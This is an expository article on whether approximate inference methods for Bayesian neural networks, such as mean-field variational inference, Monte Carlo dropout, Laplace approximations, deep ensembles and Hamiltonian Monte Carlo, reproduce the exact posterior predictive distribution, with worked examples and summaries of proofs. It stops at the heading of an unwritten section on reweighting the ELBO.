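# Whether uncertainty estimates from approximate Bayesian neural networks reflect the exact posterior's predictive distribution

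## Exact and approximate predictive distributions in Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single fixed value for each. Before training, this distribution expresses the modeller's assumptions about the weights. Bayes' rule combines those assumptions with the training data, and the network's prediction for a new input is an average over all the weight settings that remain plausible. When those settings give different predictions for an input, the averaged prediction spreads out, so a user can see that the data left the answer uncertain. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace the approach to work by David MacKay and Radford Neal in the 1990s.

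Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of practical size, so practitioners use approximations that need less computation. These have proved useful for choosing which data to label next and for spotting unfamiliar inputs. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) points out that this usefulness could come from Bayesian reasoning or equally from peculiarities of the approximations, and that the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

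### The model and its integral

A modeller has to supply two ingredients. The prior, $p(\theta)$, is a distribution over the network's parameters $\theta$, meaning all its weights and biases. The likelihood, $p(D\mid\theta)$, is the probability of the observed outputs in the dataset $D$ if $\theta$ were the right setting. In regression the usual likelihood treats each output as the network's value $f_\theta(x)$ plus Gaussian noise; in classification the network outputs class probabilities directly. Bayes' rule turns the two into the posterior:

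$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The denominator $p(D)$ is called the evidence. The exact predictive for an output $y_*$ at a new input $x_*$ is then

$$p(y_*\mid x_*,D)=\int p(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta .$$

Both integrals also arise in other Bayesian models, and they have a closed form for linear regression with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise. A neural network's output is a non-linear function of its weights, so the integral of likelihood times prior has no known closed form. Evaluating it on a grid is also infeasible. A small network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 50 units has 201 parameters, and trying ten values for each would take $10^{201}$ evaluations. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) describes the modern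 case as an integral over millions of dimensions, under a posterior with many separate peaks.

One can compute the numerator of Bayes' rule, the likelihood times the prior, at any single weight setting. All the approximations use this product or its gradient.

### How the approximations produce predictions

Most methods put a more convenient distribution $q(\theta)$ in place of the posterior, draw $M$ weight settings from it and average the resulting predictions:

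$$p(y_*\mid x_*,D)\approx\int p(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)\,q(\theta)\,d\theta\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y_*\mid x_*,\theta_m).$$

That line contains two approximations, $q$ and the finite average. More draws reduce the error from the finite average but not the error from a poor $q$. The middle expression is the approximate predictive, and its fidelity is how closely it matches the exact predictive of the same model. Fidelity differs from accuracy (whether predictions are right) and from calibration (whether events assigned a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time).

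Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) takes $q$ to be a set of independent Gaussians, one per weight, each with its own mean and variance. Training adjusts those means and variances to maximise the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\mathcal{L}(q)=\mathbb{E}_q\big(\log p(D\mid\theta)\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term rewards fit to the data and the second penalises distance from the prior. The gap between $\log p(D)$ and the ELBO is exactly the divergence from $q$ to the posterior, so raising the bound brings $q$ closer to the posterior without requiring $p(D)$. However, $q$ cannot represent correlations between weights. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) note in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that the true posterior lies outside the chosen family in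 all relevant cases, so the result is biased however long the training.

Dropout is a common training technique that deletes hidden units at random to reduce overfitting, and users normally switch it off after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on, runs the same input through the network $T$ times with different random deletions, and averages the outputs to make a prediction. In regression, the predictive variance is the variance of those $T$ outputs plus a noise term $\tau^{-1}$. They derived this as variational inference in a deep Gaussian process, with $q$ a distribution that sets random columns of the weight matrices to zero. Foong and colleagues note that the training objective is not strictly an ELBO. Gillis and Trappenberg raise the practical concern that the dropout rate controls both the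 strength of regularisation and the size of the reported uncertainty.

The Laplace approximation works on a network after training. It takes the trained weights $\hat\theta$ as a peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian there, with covariance

$$\Sigma=\Big(-\nabla^2_\theta\log p(\theta\mid D)\big|_{\theta=\hat\theta}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The sharper the peak, the smaller the variances. The evidence drops out because it does not depend on $\theta$. *Laplace Redux* (2021) promoted the method because it can take little extra computation, with some versions needing little more than an existing trained model. A popular variant also replaces the network with its linear approximation around $\hat\theta$, which keeps the trained network's prediction as the predictive mean. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) describes this as an advantage over methods that give up some accuracy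 for better uncertainty estimates. However, it can make the approximation less faithful to the exact posterior, whose predictive mean is an average over many networks and need not match the output of one.

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, often five, trained from different random starting points, without defining an explicit $q$. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) presented this as a non-Bayesian approach to uncertainty. Other researchers have since interpreted the ensemble as a rough Bayesian average in which each network represents a different peak of the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, accept it as a valid posterior approximation only in special cases. An ordinary ensemble does not represent the spread around each peak, and it weights every network equally, regardless of how much posterior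 probability surrounds it.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods sample a network's weights so that, in the long run, they visit each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. Predictions are averaged over the sampled weights. Stochastic-gradient MCMC needs less computation because it calculates each step from a small batch of data, then adds noise of a suitable size. Izmailov and colleagues call such samplers fundamentally biased because they omit the accept-or-reject correction that would cancel the error from taking finite steps, and because the randomness of the batches changes the distribution that the chain converges to. Sommer and Rügamer accept that this bias exists but argue that, with small enough steps, it usually matters less than a bad starting point or too few samples.

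Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is low where the posterior is high. It gives the particle a random push and simulates its motion in many small steps, each using the gradient over the full dataset. It then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. As the run gets longer, the distribution of the samples converges to the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues report that a single sample can require tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

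### What can stand in for the exact answer

Researchers usually measure fidelity against long HMC runs. But a finite run is still an approximation, and Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks with a realistic amount of compute. The result of such a run is better called a reference posterior than an exact one.

The infinite-width Gaussian process offers a check by a completely different route. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. If the prior variance of each weight shrinks in proportion to the number of inputs to its layer, then a BNN's prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process as the layers widen. For regression with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, exact inference in that limit is ordinary linear algebra:

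$$\mu(x_*)=k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad v(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_* .$$

Here $k$ is a covariance function fixed by the architecture and the prior, $K$ contains its values between pairs of training inputs, $k_*$ contains its values between the new input $x_*$ and the training inputs, and $y$ contains the training outputs. The results are the mean and variance of the function at $x_*$, and computing them requires no sampling or convergence checks.

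Convergence of the *prior* to a Gaussian process had been proved for some years, but convergence of the posterior had only experimental support. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that the exact posterior over functions also converges, provided the likelihood is continuous and bounded and depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. They also tested this on a very small dataset by rejection sampling, which draws weights from the prior and keeps each draw with a probability set by how well it fits the data. The draws that are kept are exact samples from the posterior. With three hidden layers, the network's posterior mean and covariance approached the Gaussian process values as the width rose from 1 to 1,000. Between 3,187 and 8,596 of the two million draws at each width were kept, which shows why rejection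 sampling is impractical on real datasets.

A Gaussian process gives the exact predictive distribution for a network with infinitely many hidden units, and the limit theorem does not specify how wide a finite network must be for the approximation to be good. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reported close agreement with finite BNNs in several cases and recommended making the comparison routinely. In classification, the posterior is no longer Gaussian and the formulas above do not apply. Because long HMC runs and the Gaussian process have different weaknesses, the most convincing small-scale evidence uses both as references. When they agree, there is good reason to think both are near the exact predictive distribution.

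### Weight space and function space

The substitutes for the posterior described above are all distributions in weight space. A prediction depends only on the function that the weights produce, so for nearly every use the distribution that matters is the one in function space. A distribution over weights translates into one over functions less directly than it seems to.

In the network with 50 hidden units, renumbering the units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, and there are $50!$ ways to do it (about $3\times10^{64}$). If the posterior consisted of that many well-separated identical copies of one peak, an approximation that captured one copy perfectly and missed all the others would make predictions that match the exact posterior's, even though its KL divergence in weight space would be large, at $\log 50!$, or about 148.

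Conversely, a seemingly harmless assumption about weights can have a large effect on functions. Foong and colleagues proved that in networks with one hidden layer, assuming independent weights can prevent uncertainty from rising in a gap between two groups of data. Hron and colleagues showed that as layers widen, the posterior over every parameter except the output bias converges, in the sense they use, to the same limit as the prior, while the posterior over functions still fits the data. Comparing individual weights can therefore mislead in either direction, so a test of fidelity has to compare predictions.

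### Splitting the uncertainty

Total predictive uncertainty mixes two things. One is noise in the outputs, which would remain even if the right weights were known; the literature calls it aleatoric uncertainty. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the weights and which more data can reduce. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out two ways to separate them. For a numerical output, the law of total variance gives

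$$\mathrm{Var}(y_*\mid x_*,D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\big(\mathrm{Var}(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)\big)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta\mid D}\big(\mathbb{E}(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

With Gaussian noise of fixed size, the noise term is just $\sigma^2$ and the epistemic term is the variance of the network's output across plausible weights. The second split uses entropy $H$, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is:

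$$\underbrace{I(y_*;\theta\mid x_*,D)}_{\text{epistemic}}=\underbrace{H(y_*\mid x_*,D)}_{\text{total}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\big(H(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)\big)}_{\text{noise}} .$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the output and the weights, which is how much an observer would learn about the weights from the label.

Suppose a two-class problem has two equally plausible weight settings. If both give each class a probability of one half, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it noise, and the mutual information is zero. If one setting gives the first class a probability of one and the other gives the second class a probability of one, the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic. The averaged prediction is fifty-fifty in both cases. An approximation can therefore match the exact predictive distribution at a single input and still get the epistemic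 part completely wrong, so anyone claiming that an approximation is faithful has to state which quantity they mean.

Both splits have been criticized. Variance depends only on means and spreads, and *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that mutual information detects disagreements about the shape of a distribution that variance misses. If one weight setting puts the output near 0 and another puts it near either −1 or +1 with equal odds, their means agree and the epistemic variance is zero. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats an objection by Wimmer and colleagues that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. In the two-class case, a belief spread evenly over every possible class probability gives only about 0.28 bits, while two equally likely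 settings that are certain of opposite classes give a full bit.

The split also depends on the model. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which a coarse model treats as noise but a model that tracks the die's motion in enough detail can predict. The inference method matters too. Depeweg and colleagues compared three versions of a variational method with HMC on small problems, using networks with two hidden layers of 20 units plus an extra random input to capture complex noise. One version divided the uncertainty much as HMC did, but the other two, including standard variational Bayes, did not. In practice, a reported "epistemic uncertainty" is therefore always computed under some approximate posterior $q$.

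### The open question

Foong and colleagues gave two criteria for an approximate method. The family of distributions it searches must contain a good approximation to the posterior, and the method must then find one. A better optimiser or longer training cannot make up for a family that contains no good approximation. When the family does contain one but training does not find it, the problem is the objective or the optimiser. The criteria fit MFVI and dropout most naturally. HMC is not restricted to such a family, so its typical failure is stopping too soon.

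By a "good" approximation they mean one that keeps the features of the exact posterior, in function space, that matter for the task at hand. This standard is reasonably looser than full fidelity, because some tasks need only the order of the uncertainty scores. Active learning, which chooses the next data points to label, often just picks the input with the highest score, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs can work from the ranking alone. Dividing every epistemic variance by ten would be a large error in the approximation, but it would not change the result of either procedure.

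Foong and colleagues noted that BNNs had given useful uncertainty estimates on a range of tasks, but they left open how far this was "attributable to a resemblance between the approximate and exact predictive posteriors". In their own active learning experiment, poor approximations did harm on one dataset, and the result does not explain the successes on other tasks.

The literature often conflates three questions about approximate Bayesian neural networks. The first is how closely the approximate predictive distribution matches a reference for the same model, and the second is how well the method performs on a task. Each can be measured without the other. The third is whether the match explains the performance, which is by far the hardest to establish because a method can match well and perform well for an unrelated reason. The best evidence would come from holding the architecture, prior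 and likelihood fixed, improving only the inference, and checking whether performance also improves.

Izmailov and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results do not imply an accurate approximation to the Bayesian average. This warning applies to sampling as much as to other methods. Sommer and Rügamer cite a result on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in which sampling had an average log predictive density of −0.26 and a deep ensemble had −0.30 (higher is better). This is evidence that sampling is useful, but it does not measure how close either method is to the exact predictive distribution.

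The exact predictive distribution is defined only for a stated prior and likelihood, and changing either gives a new one that may be very different. A deep ensemble often comes with no stated prior, so someone has to choose a model before the ensemble can be compared with an exact predictive. Common training practices also make the likelihood ambiguous. Izmailov and colleagues avoided random alterations of the training images because the result has no clear interpretation as a likelihood, and they replaced batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, because it makes training examples depend on one another. For many networks in everyday use, it is not clear what the exact predictive would be.

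A model can be unreasonable even when inference is exact. A common default gives every weight an independent Gaussian prior with variance one, whatever the size of the network. Foong and colleagues calculate that with four hidden layers of 50 units, this implies a prior standard deviation of around 1,000 for the network's output at the origin, when normalised data have a standard deviation of one. They used priors of moderate size in their own study, but noted that an unreasonable prior combined with poor inference could conceivably give useful uncertainty estimates that have little to do with the exact predictive. For example, if the prior is so wide that the exact predictive has a standard deviation of 100 where about 1 would be right, an approximation that understates it a hundredfold would give a sensible estimate. More accurate inference would then make the estimate worse, because it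 would remove the error that offsets the bad prior.

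## Proofs about what mean-field and dropout approximations can represent

Suppose a linear model predicts $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and its exact posterior gives each weight a variance of 1, with a correlation of −0.9 between them. This can happen when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal throughout the training data, which determines the sum of the weights fairly well but leaves their difference uncertain. MFVI approximates this posterior with two independent Gaussians. The pair that minimizes the KL divergence gives each weight the variance it would have if the other weight were known, which is $1-0.9^2=0.19$.

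At the input $(1,1)$, the exact predictive variance is $1+1-1.8=0.2$, and the mean-field variance is $0.19+0.19=0.38$. At $(1,-1)$, the exact variance is $1+1+1.8=3.8$, and the mean-field variance is still $0.38$. The mean-field variance is therefore almost twice the exact variance at the first input and a tenth of it at the second, although the predictive mean is correct at both.

Rescaling the mean-field variance can't fix this. Multiplying it by ten would make it correct at $(1,-1)$ but 19 times too large at $(1,1)$. A method that looks for the most uncertain input also couldn't rank these two, because their mean-field variances are equal even though their exact variances differ by a factor of 19.

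*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) showed that the pattern is general in Bayesian linear regression, according to the summary in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026). Mean-field inference overstates the predictive variance at inputs that resemble the training data and understates it in other directions. Mean-field methods are therefore always overconfident about the weights but not always about the predictions, contrary to common belief.

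The error can also affect the prior if the modeller uses the ELBO to tune it. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (Ober, 2022) gives an example with 12 features in which a Gaussian with full correlations recovered both the exact posterior and the true prior standard deviation of 0.155. The mean-field fit estimated that standard deviation as 0.092.

### Gaps between data in networks with one hidden layer

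In a linear model, allowing the two weights to be correlated solves the problem. A neural network is harder to analyse because independent weights can still combine into complicated distributions over functions. Foong and colleagues asked whether those distributions can show in-between uncertainty, meaning raised uncertainty in a gap between well-separated regions of data. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

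$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\psi(a_i(x))+b,\qquad a_i(x)=\sum_d u_{id}x_d+v_i,\qquad \psi(a)=\max(0,a).$$

Take two inputs $p$ and $q$, and a third input $r$ on the straight line between them. For every distribution that makes all the weights and biases independent Gaussians,

$$\mathrm{Var}(f(r))\le \mathrm{Var}(f(p))+\mathrm{Var}(f(q))$$

provided that one of these conditions holds:

- the segment from $p$ to $q$ passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$ are;
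- the segment crosses a plane $x_d=0$ at right angles, and $r$ is closer to that plane than both $p$ and $q$ are.

Monte Carlo dropout is more restricted. If dropout deletes hidden units but not inputs, the variance of $f(x)$ is a convex function of $x$, so the variance along any line segment can't exceed the larger of its values at the two ends.

Suppose the data form clusters at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, and the output has a standard deviation of 0.1 at each. The variance at each cluster is then 0.01, so a mean-field network's variance in the gap can be at most 0.02, which is a standard deviation of about 0.14. Dropout's limit is a standard deviation of 0.1. If the exact predictive has a standard deviation of 1 in the middle of the gap, mean-field understates it by a factor of at least seven and dropout by at least ten. To reach 1 there, a mean-field network would need a standard deviation of about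 0.7 at both clusters, or higher at one of them, where the data should have made it small.

These limits apply to every member of the approximating family. Foong and colleagues checked this by training networks of 50 hidden units to match a target variance function with a hump in the gap, instead of optimizing the ELBO. In both families, the fitted variance was too low near the middle and too high further out. The mean-field bound also applies to other methods that use independent Gaussians, such as a Laplace approximation with a diagonal covariance.

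### Where the proof uses independence

The proof splits the variance according to whether it comes from the first layer's parameters, $\theta_{\text{in}}$, or from the output weights and bias:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f(x))=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big(\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid\theta_{\text{in}})\big)}_{\text{output layer}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}(f(x)\mid\theta_{\text{in}})\big)}_{\text{first layer}} .$$

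Once the first layer is known, each hidden unit's output $\psi(a_i(x))$ is an ordinary number. The variance that remains is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid\theta_{\text{in}})=\sum_i\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(w_i,w_j)\,\psi(a_i(x))\,\psi(a_j(x))+\mathrm{Var}(b).$$

If the output weights are independent, every term with $i\neq j$ is zero, leaving $\sum_i\mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,\psi(a_i(x))^2+\mathrm{Var}(b)$. A squared ReLU is flat on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is also convex, and so is its average over the first layer. This average therefore can't be higher between two points than it is at both of them. With dropout on the hidden units only, the first layer isn't random, so the first-layer term is zero and the proof is complete.

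A network with one input and three hidden units shows how much the missing terms matter. Let the units' outputs be $\psi(x+1)$, $\psi(x)$ and $\psi(x-1)$, and let the output weights be $z$, $-2z$ and $z$, where $z$ is a single standard Gaussian variable. Then $f$ is a triangle of random height. It has in-between uncertainty, since its variance is 1 at $x=0$ and zero at $x=\pm1$. If the weights are instead independent with the same variances (1, 4 and 1), the variance at $x=0$ is still 1, but at $x=1$ it rises from zero to 8 because the covariances between the weights no longer cancel it.

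The mean-field case is harder because the first layer is random too. Independence turns the first-layer term into a sum over hidden units, $\sum_i\mathbb{E}(w_i)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\psi(a_i(x)))$, and these variances need not be convex. But along the lines the theorem covers, the variance of $a_i$ is smallest at the origin or the plane and grows equally in both directions, while its mean can rise in only one direction. So each unit's output variance at $r$ can't exceed its value at the endpoint its mean rises towards. Some units' means rise towards $p$ and others' towards $q$, so the bound adds the two endpoint variances instead of taking the larger one.

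The restriction doesn't depend on the output weights being Gaussian. A more general version by Foong and colleagues allows the weights leaving each hidden unit to have any distribution with finite variance, including one with heavier tails than a Gaussian, as long as weights from different units are independent given the first layer.

### How far the restriction reaches

The restriction in these theorems makes the approximations unfaithful only if the network's exact posterior has in-between uncertainty, which the theorems don't prove. Exact Bayesian linear regression, for example, also has a convex predictive variance. To show that the network's exact posterior does have in-between uncertainty, Foong and colleagues relied on small experiments with HMC and the infinite-width Gaussian process.

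Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, accept the proofs but point out limits to the mean-field one. In classification, it applies to the raw outputs from which the network computes class probabilities, not to the variability of the final decision. It also depends on where the data lie, since shifting or rotating the inputs can mean a line no longer meets its conditions. Finally, it weakens in high dimensions, because bounding the variance throughout a box centred on the origin requires adding up the variances at all the corners. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners, so the variance inside could be 1,024 times the average at the corners.

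That figure overstates the objection about dimension. If two clusters lie on opposite sides of the origin, the line between them meets the first condition, and the bound is the sum of two variances in any number of dimensions. The dropout result doesn't loosen with dimension either, though in a high-dimensional space few new inputs may lie between the training points. The proof's dependence on the origin is a real gap, which Foong and colleagues could address only with experiments, in which other lines gave much the same results.

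### What a second hidden layer makes possible

Adding one more hidden layer removes the restriction. Foong and colleagues proved that for any continuous mean function $g(x)$ and any continuous, non-negative variance function $h(x)$ on a closed and bounded region of inputs, some ReLU network with two hidden layers has a mean-field distribution that matches both as closely as one likes. The same is true of dropout, provided it doesn't delete inputs.

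The mean-field construction uses the first two layers as an almost deterministic network, by making the variances of their weights tiny. A standard result says that a wide enough deterministic network can approximate any continuous function. One unit in the second hidden layer therefore computes $g(x)$, shifted by a constant to keep it positive, and another computes $\sqrt{h(x)}$. The output weight on the first of these units is almost exactly 1. The weight on the other, $w$, has mean 0 and variance 1. After the output bias reverses the shift,

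$$f(x)\approx g(x)+w\sqrt{h(x)},$$

which has mean $g(x)$ and variance $h(x)$. Since $h$ can be any shape, it can have a hump in a gap.

Dropout can't make individual weights nearly certain, so the construction for dropout matches the mean by averaging many copies of a sub-network until their noise cancels. It matches the variance by adding two identical units with output weights of $+1$ and $-1$, which cancel unless dropout deletes exactly one of them. At a dropout rate of 5%, this happens 9.5% of the time, so the output would stay at its mean on about nine passes out of ten and differ from it by about 3.2 standard deviations on the others. The output has the correct variance, but its distribution is far from Gaussian.

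In the mean-field construction, all the variation comes from the single weight $w$, so the values of $f$ at any two inputs are almost perfectly correlated wherever $h$ is positive. Suppose the values at two inputs in separate gaps each have a variance of 1. If they are independent under the exact posterior, their difference has a variance of 2 there, but about zero under the construction. The theorem covers only the mean and variance at each input, not the rest of the distribution or how predictions at different inputs depend on one another.

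The result also does not guarantee that maximising the ELBO leads to such a distribution, and the KL penalty gives a reason to doubt it. Under a standard Gaussian prior, a weight with mean $\mu$ and variance $s$ adds $\tfrac12(\mu^2+s-1-\log s)$ to the penalty. Shrinking one standard deviation to 0.001 adds about 6.4. With one input, 50 units in the first hidden layer and two in the second, the nearly deterministic part has 202 weights and biases, so the total is about 1,300 before counting the means. A precise fit to the data might offset some of that. But the likelihood term depends only on predictions at the training inputs, so extra variance in an empty gap does not improve it. In Foong and colleagues' experiments with deeper networks, training did lose in-between uncertainty.

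If dropout deletes inputs as well as hidden units, no universal result can hold at any depth. A network with a single input and dropout rate $p$ loses that input with probability $p$, and it then gives the same output everywhere. If the standard deviation is below $\epsilon$ at two points, the means there can therefore differ by at most $2\epsilon\sqrt{2/p}$. At a 5% dropout rate this bound is about $12.6\,\epsilon$, so standard deviations below 0.01 limit the difference to about 0.13. The bound loosens quickly as inputs are added, because for two arbitrary points the argument requires dropout to delete every input at once.

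### The argument that depth makes independence harmless

Farquhar and colleagues draw a much more optimistic conclusion from similar mathematics. They argue that a simple weight distribution in a deep network can give similar predictions to a complicated one in a shallow network, and they divide this claim into two hypotheses. The "weight distribution hypothesis" is that for any BNN with fully correlated weights, some deeper BNN with independent weights has a similar predictive distribution. The "true posterior hypothesis" is that a sufficiently deep and wide BNN has a mean-field distribution that reproduces any given posterior predictive with arbitrarily small error.

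Multiplying independent weights can create correlations. Suppose the two-weight example has one linear hidden unit between the inputs and the output, with incoming weights $b_1$ and $b_2$ and an outgoing weight $a$. The effective weights on the inputs are $ab_1$ and $ab_2$, which share the factor $a$. Let $a$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ be independent Gaussians with means 0, 1 and −1 and variances 0.9, $\tfrac19$ and $\tfrac19$. The effective weights then have variance 1 and correlation −0.9, and the predictive variances at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are exactly 0.2 and 3.8. The extra layer restores the correlation that the mean-field assumption removed, but the match is not perfect because a product of Gaussians is not Gaussian.

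For linear networks in general, Farquhar and colleagues proved that three layers of independent weights can produce non-zero correlations between every pair of effective weights. They can also exactly reproduce the matrix variate Gaussian, which researchers often use when they want correlated weights with a manageable amount of computation. Neither result shows that every pattern of correlation is possible. The extension to non-linear networks holds only near a given input, where a network with piecewise-linear units behaves like a linear one, and it excludes units that can switch off completely, such as ReLUs.

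Their result on the true posterior hypothesis is stronger than the universality theorem for two hidden layers in that it covers the whole predictive density at an input, not just the mean and variance. It still treats inputs one at a time, and it may require enormous width. They also acknowledge that the required distribution might have a very low ELBO, so variational inference might never find it.

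To test whether real posteriors become easier to approximate with depth, they ran HMC on a toy classification problem with 500 training points, using networks with one to ten hidden layers and about 1,000 weights each. They fitted two Gaussians to one peak of the sampled posterior, one with full correlations and one with independent weights, setting the independent variances by the rule that gave 0.19 above. The added error from assuming independence was large in shallow networks and fell rapidly with depth. For ReLU networks, however, the accuracy of the HMC samples fell from 99.7% with two hidden layers to 74.6% with ten, and they consider the samples less reliable beyond about seven layers, so the results for the deepest networks deserve some caution.

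Farquhar and colleagues also compared how well networks with independent and correlated weights performed on tasks. On the small Iris dataset, correlated weights helped with one hidden layer and made no difference in deeper networks. On CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, they used SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to weights collected during training, and allowing correlations made no visible difference to the log-likelihood. Published results on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, were mixed. For one pair of SWAG models, accuracy was 78.6% in both versions, but calibration error was 0.046 with independent weights and 0.020 with correlated ones. Farquhar and colleagues call such differences marginal, which is fair for accuracy but understates the difference in calibration error.

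The disagreement with Foong and colleagues is mostly about what counts as a good approximation. None of the theorems conflict. Foong and colleagues hold the model and prior fixed and compare predictive distributions, which is a test of fidelity. The evidence in *Liberty or Depth* answers other questions:

- The weight distribution hypothesis compares a deep network with a shallower one. These are different models with different exact predictives, so a match between them says little about the fidelity of either.
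- The HMC experiment measures distances in weight space and around a single peak. If a correlated Gaussian and an independent one are equally good there, both could still be poor substitutes for the full posterior.
- The benchmark comparisons measure usefulness.

Farquhar and colleagues tested directly for in-between uncertainty in one experiment, on a one-dimensional regression problem. A mean-field network with one hidden layer showed none, while one with three hidden layers showed some, though less than HMC. They tried a range of "temperatures" here, which change the balance between the prior and the data, and settled on 65. This changes the target distribution as well as the approximation. The result proves that such a network can show in-between uncertainty, which was their aim, but not that it would under ordinary variational inference.

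In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) later explicitly defended judging an approximation by its expected usefulness in applications. That standard is reasonable for choosing a method, but it doesn't measure fidelity to the exact posterior.

### Very wide networks

For a large class of networks, making the network wider takes mean-field inference further from the exact answer, although a universality theorem might suggest the opposite. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that as the width grows, the predictive distribution of the best mean-field approximation, the one that maximises the ELBO, converges to that of the prior, whereas the exact posterior still fits the data.

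The theorem covers fully connected networks of any fixed depth under three main assumptions:

- The prior has the scaling that leads to a Gaussian process in the limit.
- The likelihood is Gaussian with constant noise.
- The activation function is odd, meaning that $\phi(-a)=-\phi(a)$, and its slope is bounded. Tanh and linear units qualify, and a version of the theorem covers sigmoid units.

The dataset stays fixed while the width $M$ increases. In the simplest version the network also has no output bias.

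The argument compares how much KL divergence the approximation needs with how much it can afford. Under an odd activation function, the average output of a hidden unit is zero if its incoming weights and bias have mean zero. To change the predictive mean, the approximation must therefore shift the means of both the incoming and the outgoing weights, and every shift adds to the KL penalty. For one hidden layer and $D$ inputs, the resulting bound is

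$$|\mathbb{E}_q f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{prior}}f(x)|\le\frac23\sqrt{\frac{1+\|x\|^2/D}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

At an input with $\|x\|^2=D$, moving the mean by 1 requires a divergence of at least 11 in a network with 100 hidden units and at least 106 in one with 10,000.

The prior is itself a mean-field Gaussian, so the best mean-field approximation must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. Its KL penalty therefore can't exceed its improvement in fit over the prior, and for a fixed dataset that improvement has a ceiling that doesn't depend on width. As the network widens, the same KL divergence moves the predictive mean less and less. A similar argument works for the variance.

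For tanh networks, *Liberty or Depth* shows that good mean-field distributions exist, but in a wide enough network the ELBO is higher for one that resembles the prior. A better optimiser would therefore find that poor approximation more reliably.

The proven bounds are too loose to apply to networks of ordinary size. With one hidden layer, they guarantee the collapse only if the width grows faster than the square of the number of observations, and for 1,000 observations that square is a million. In practice, the effect appears at much smaller widths. On a dataset of two points with outputs of −1 and 1, Coker and colleagues found that the predictive mean was within about 0.01 of the prior mean once the width passed 1,000. On several real and synthetic datasets, the test error of tanh networks rose steadily with width.

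The theorem fails for ReLU, which is not an odd function. A ReLU unit's average output is positive and depends on the input, so shifting only the output weights, by $1/\sqrt M$ each, changes the predictive mean by a fixed, non-constant function. This shift adds only $\tfrac12$ to the KL penalty at any width. Coker and colleagues built a dataset that this shift helps fit, and a ReLU network about four million units wide fit it. On the ordinary two-point dataset, an equally wide ReLU network stayed close to the prior. Wider ReLU networks also tended to fit the other datasets less well, although it was unclear whether they were approaching the prior.

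These proofs only partly cover classification. For a logistic likelihood, Coker and colleagues proved that the mean and variance of the raw outputs revert to the prior, but they did not prove this for the entire distribution. In *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, Huix, Majewski and colleagues (2022) showed a similar collapse for both squared error and the cross-entropy loss common in classification. Their networks average over the hidden units, which makes even the prior shrink to a single function as the width grows, so the exact predictive distribution is a less interesting target.

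### Whether reweighting the ELBO restores the exact predictive

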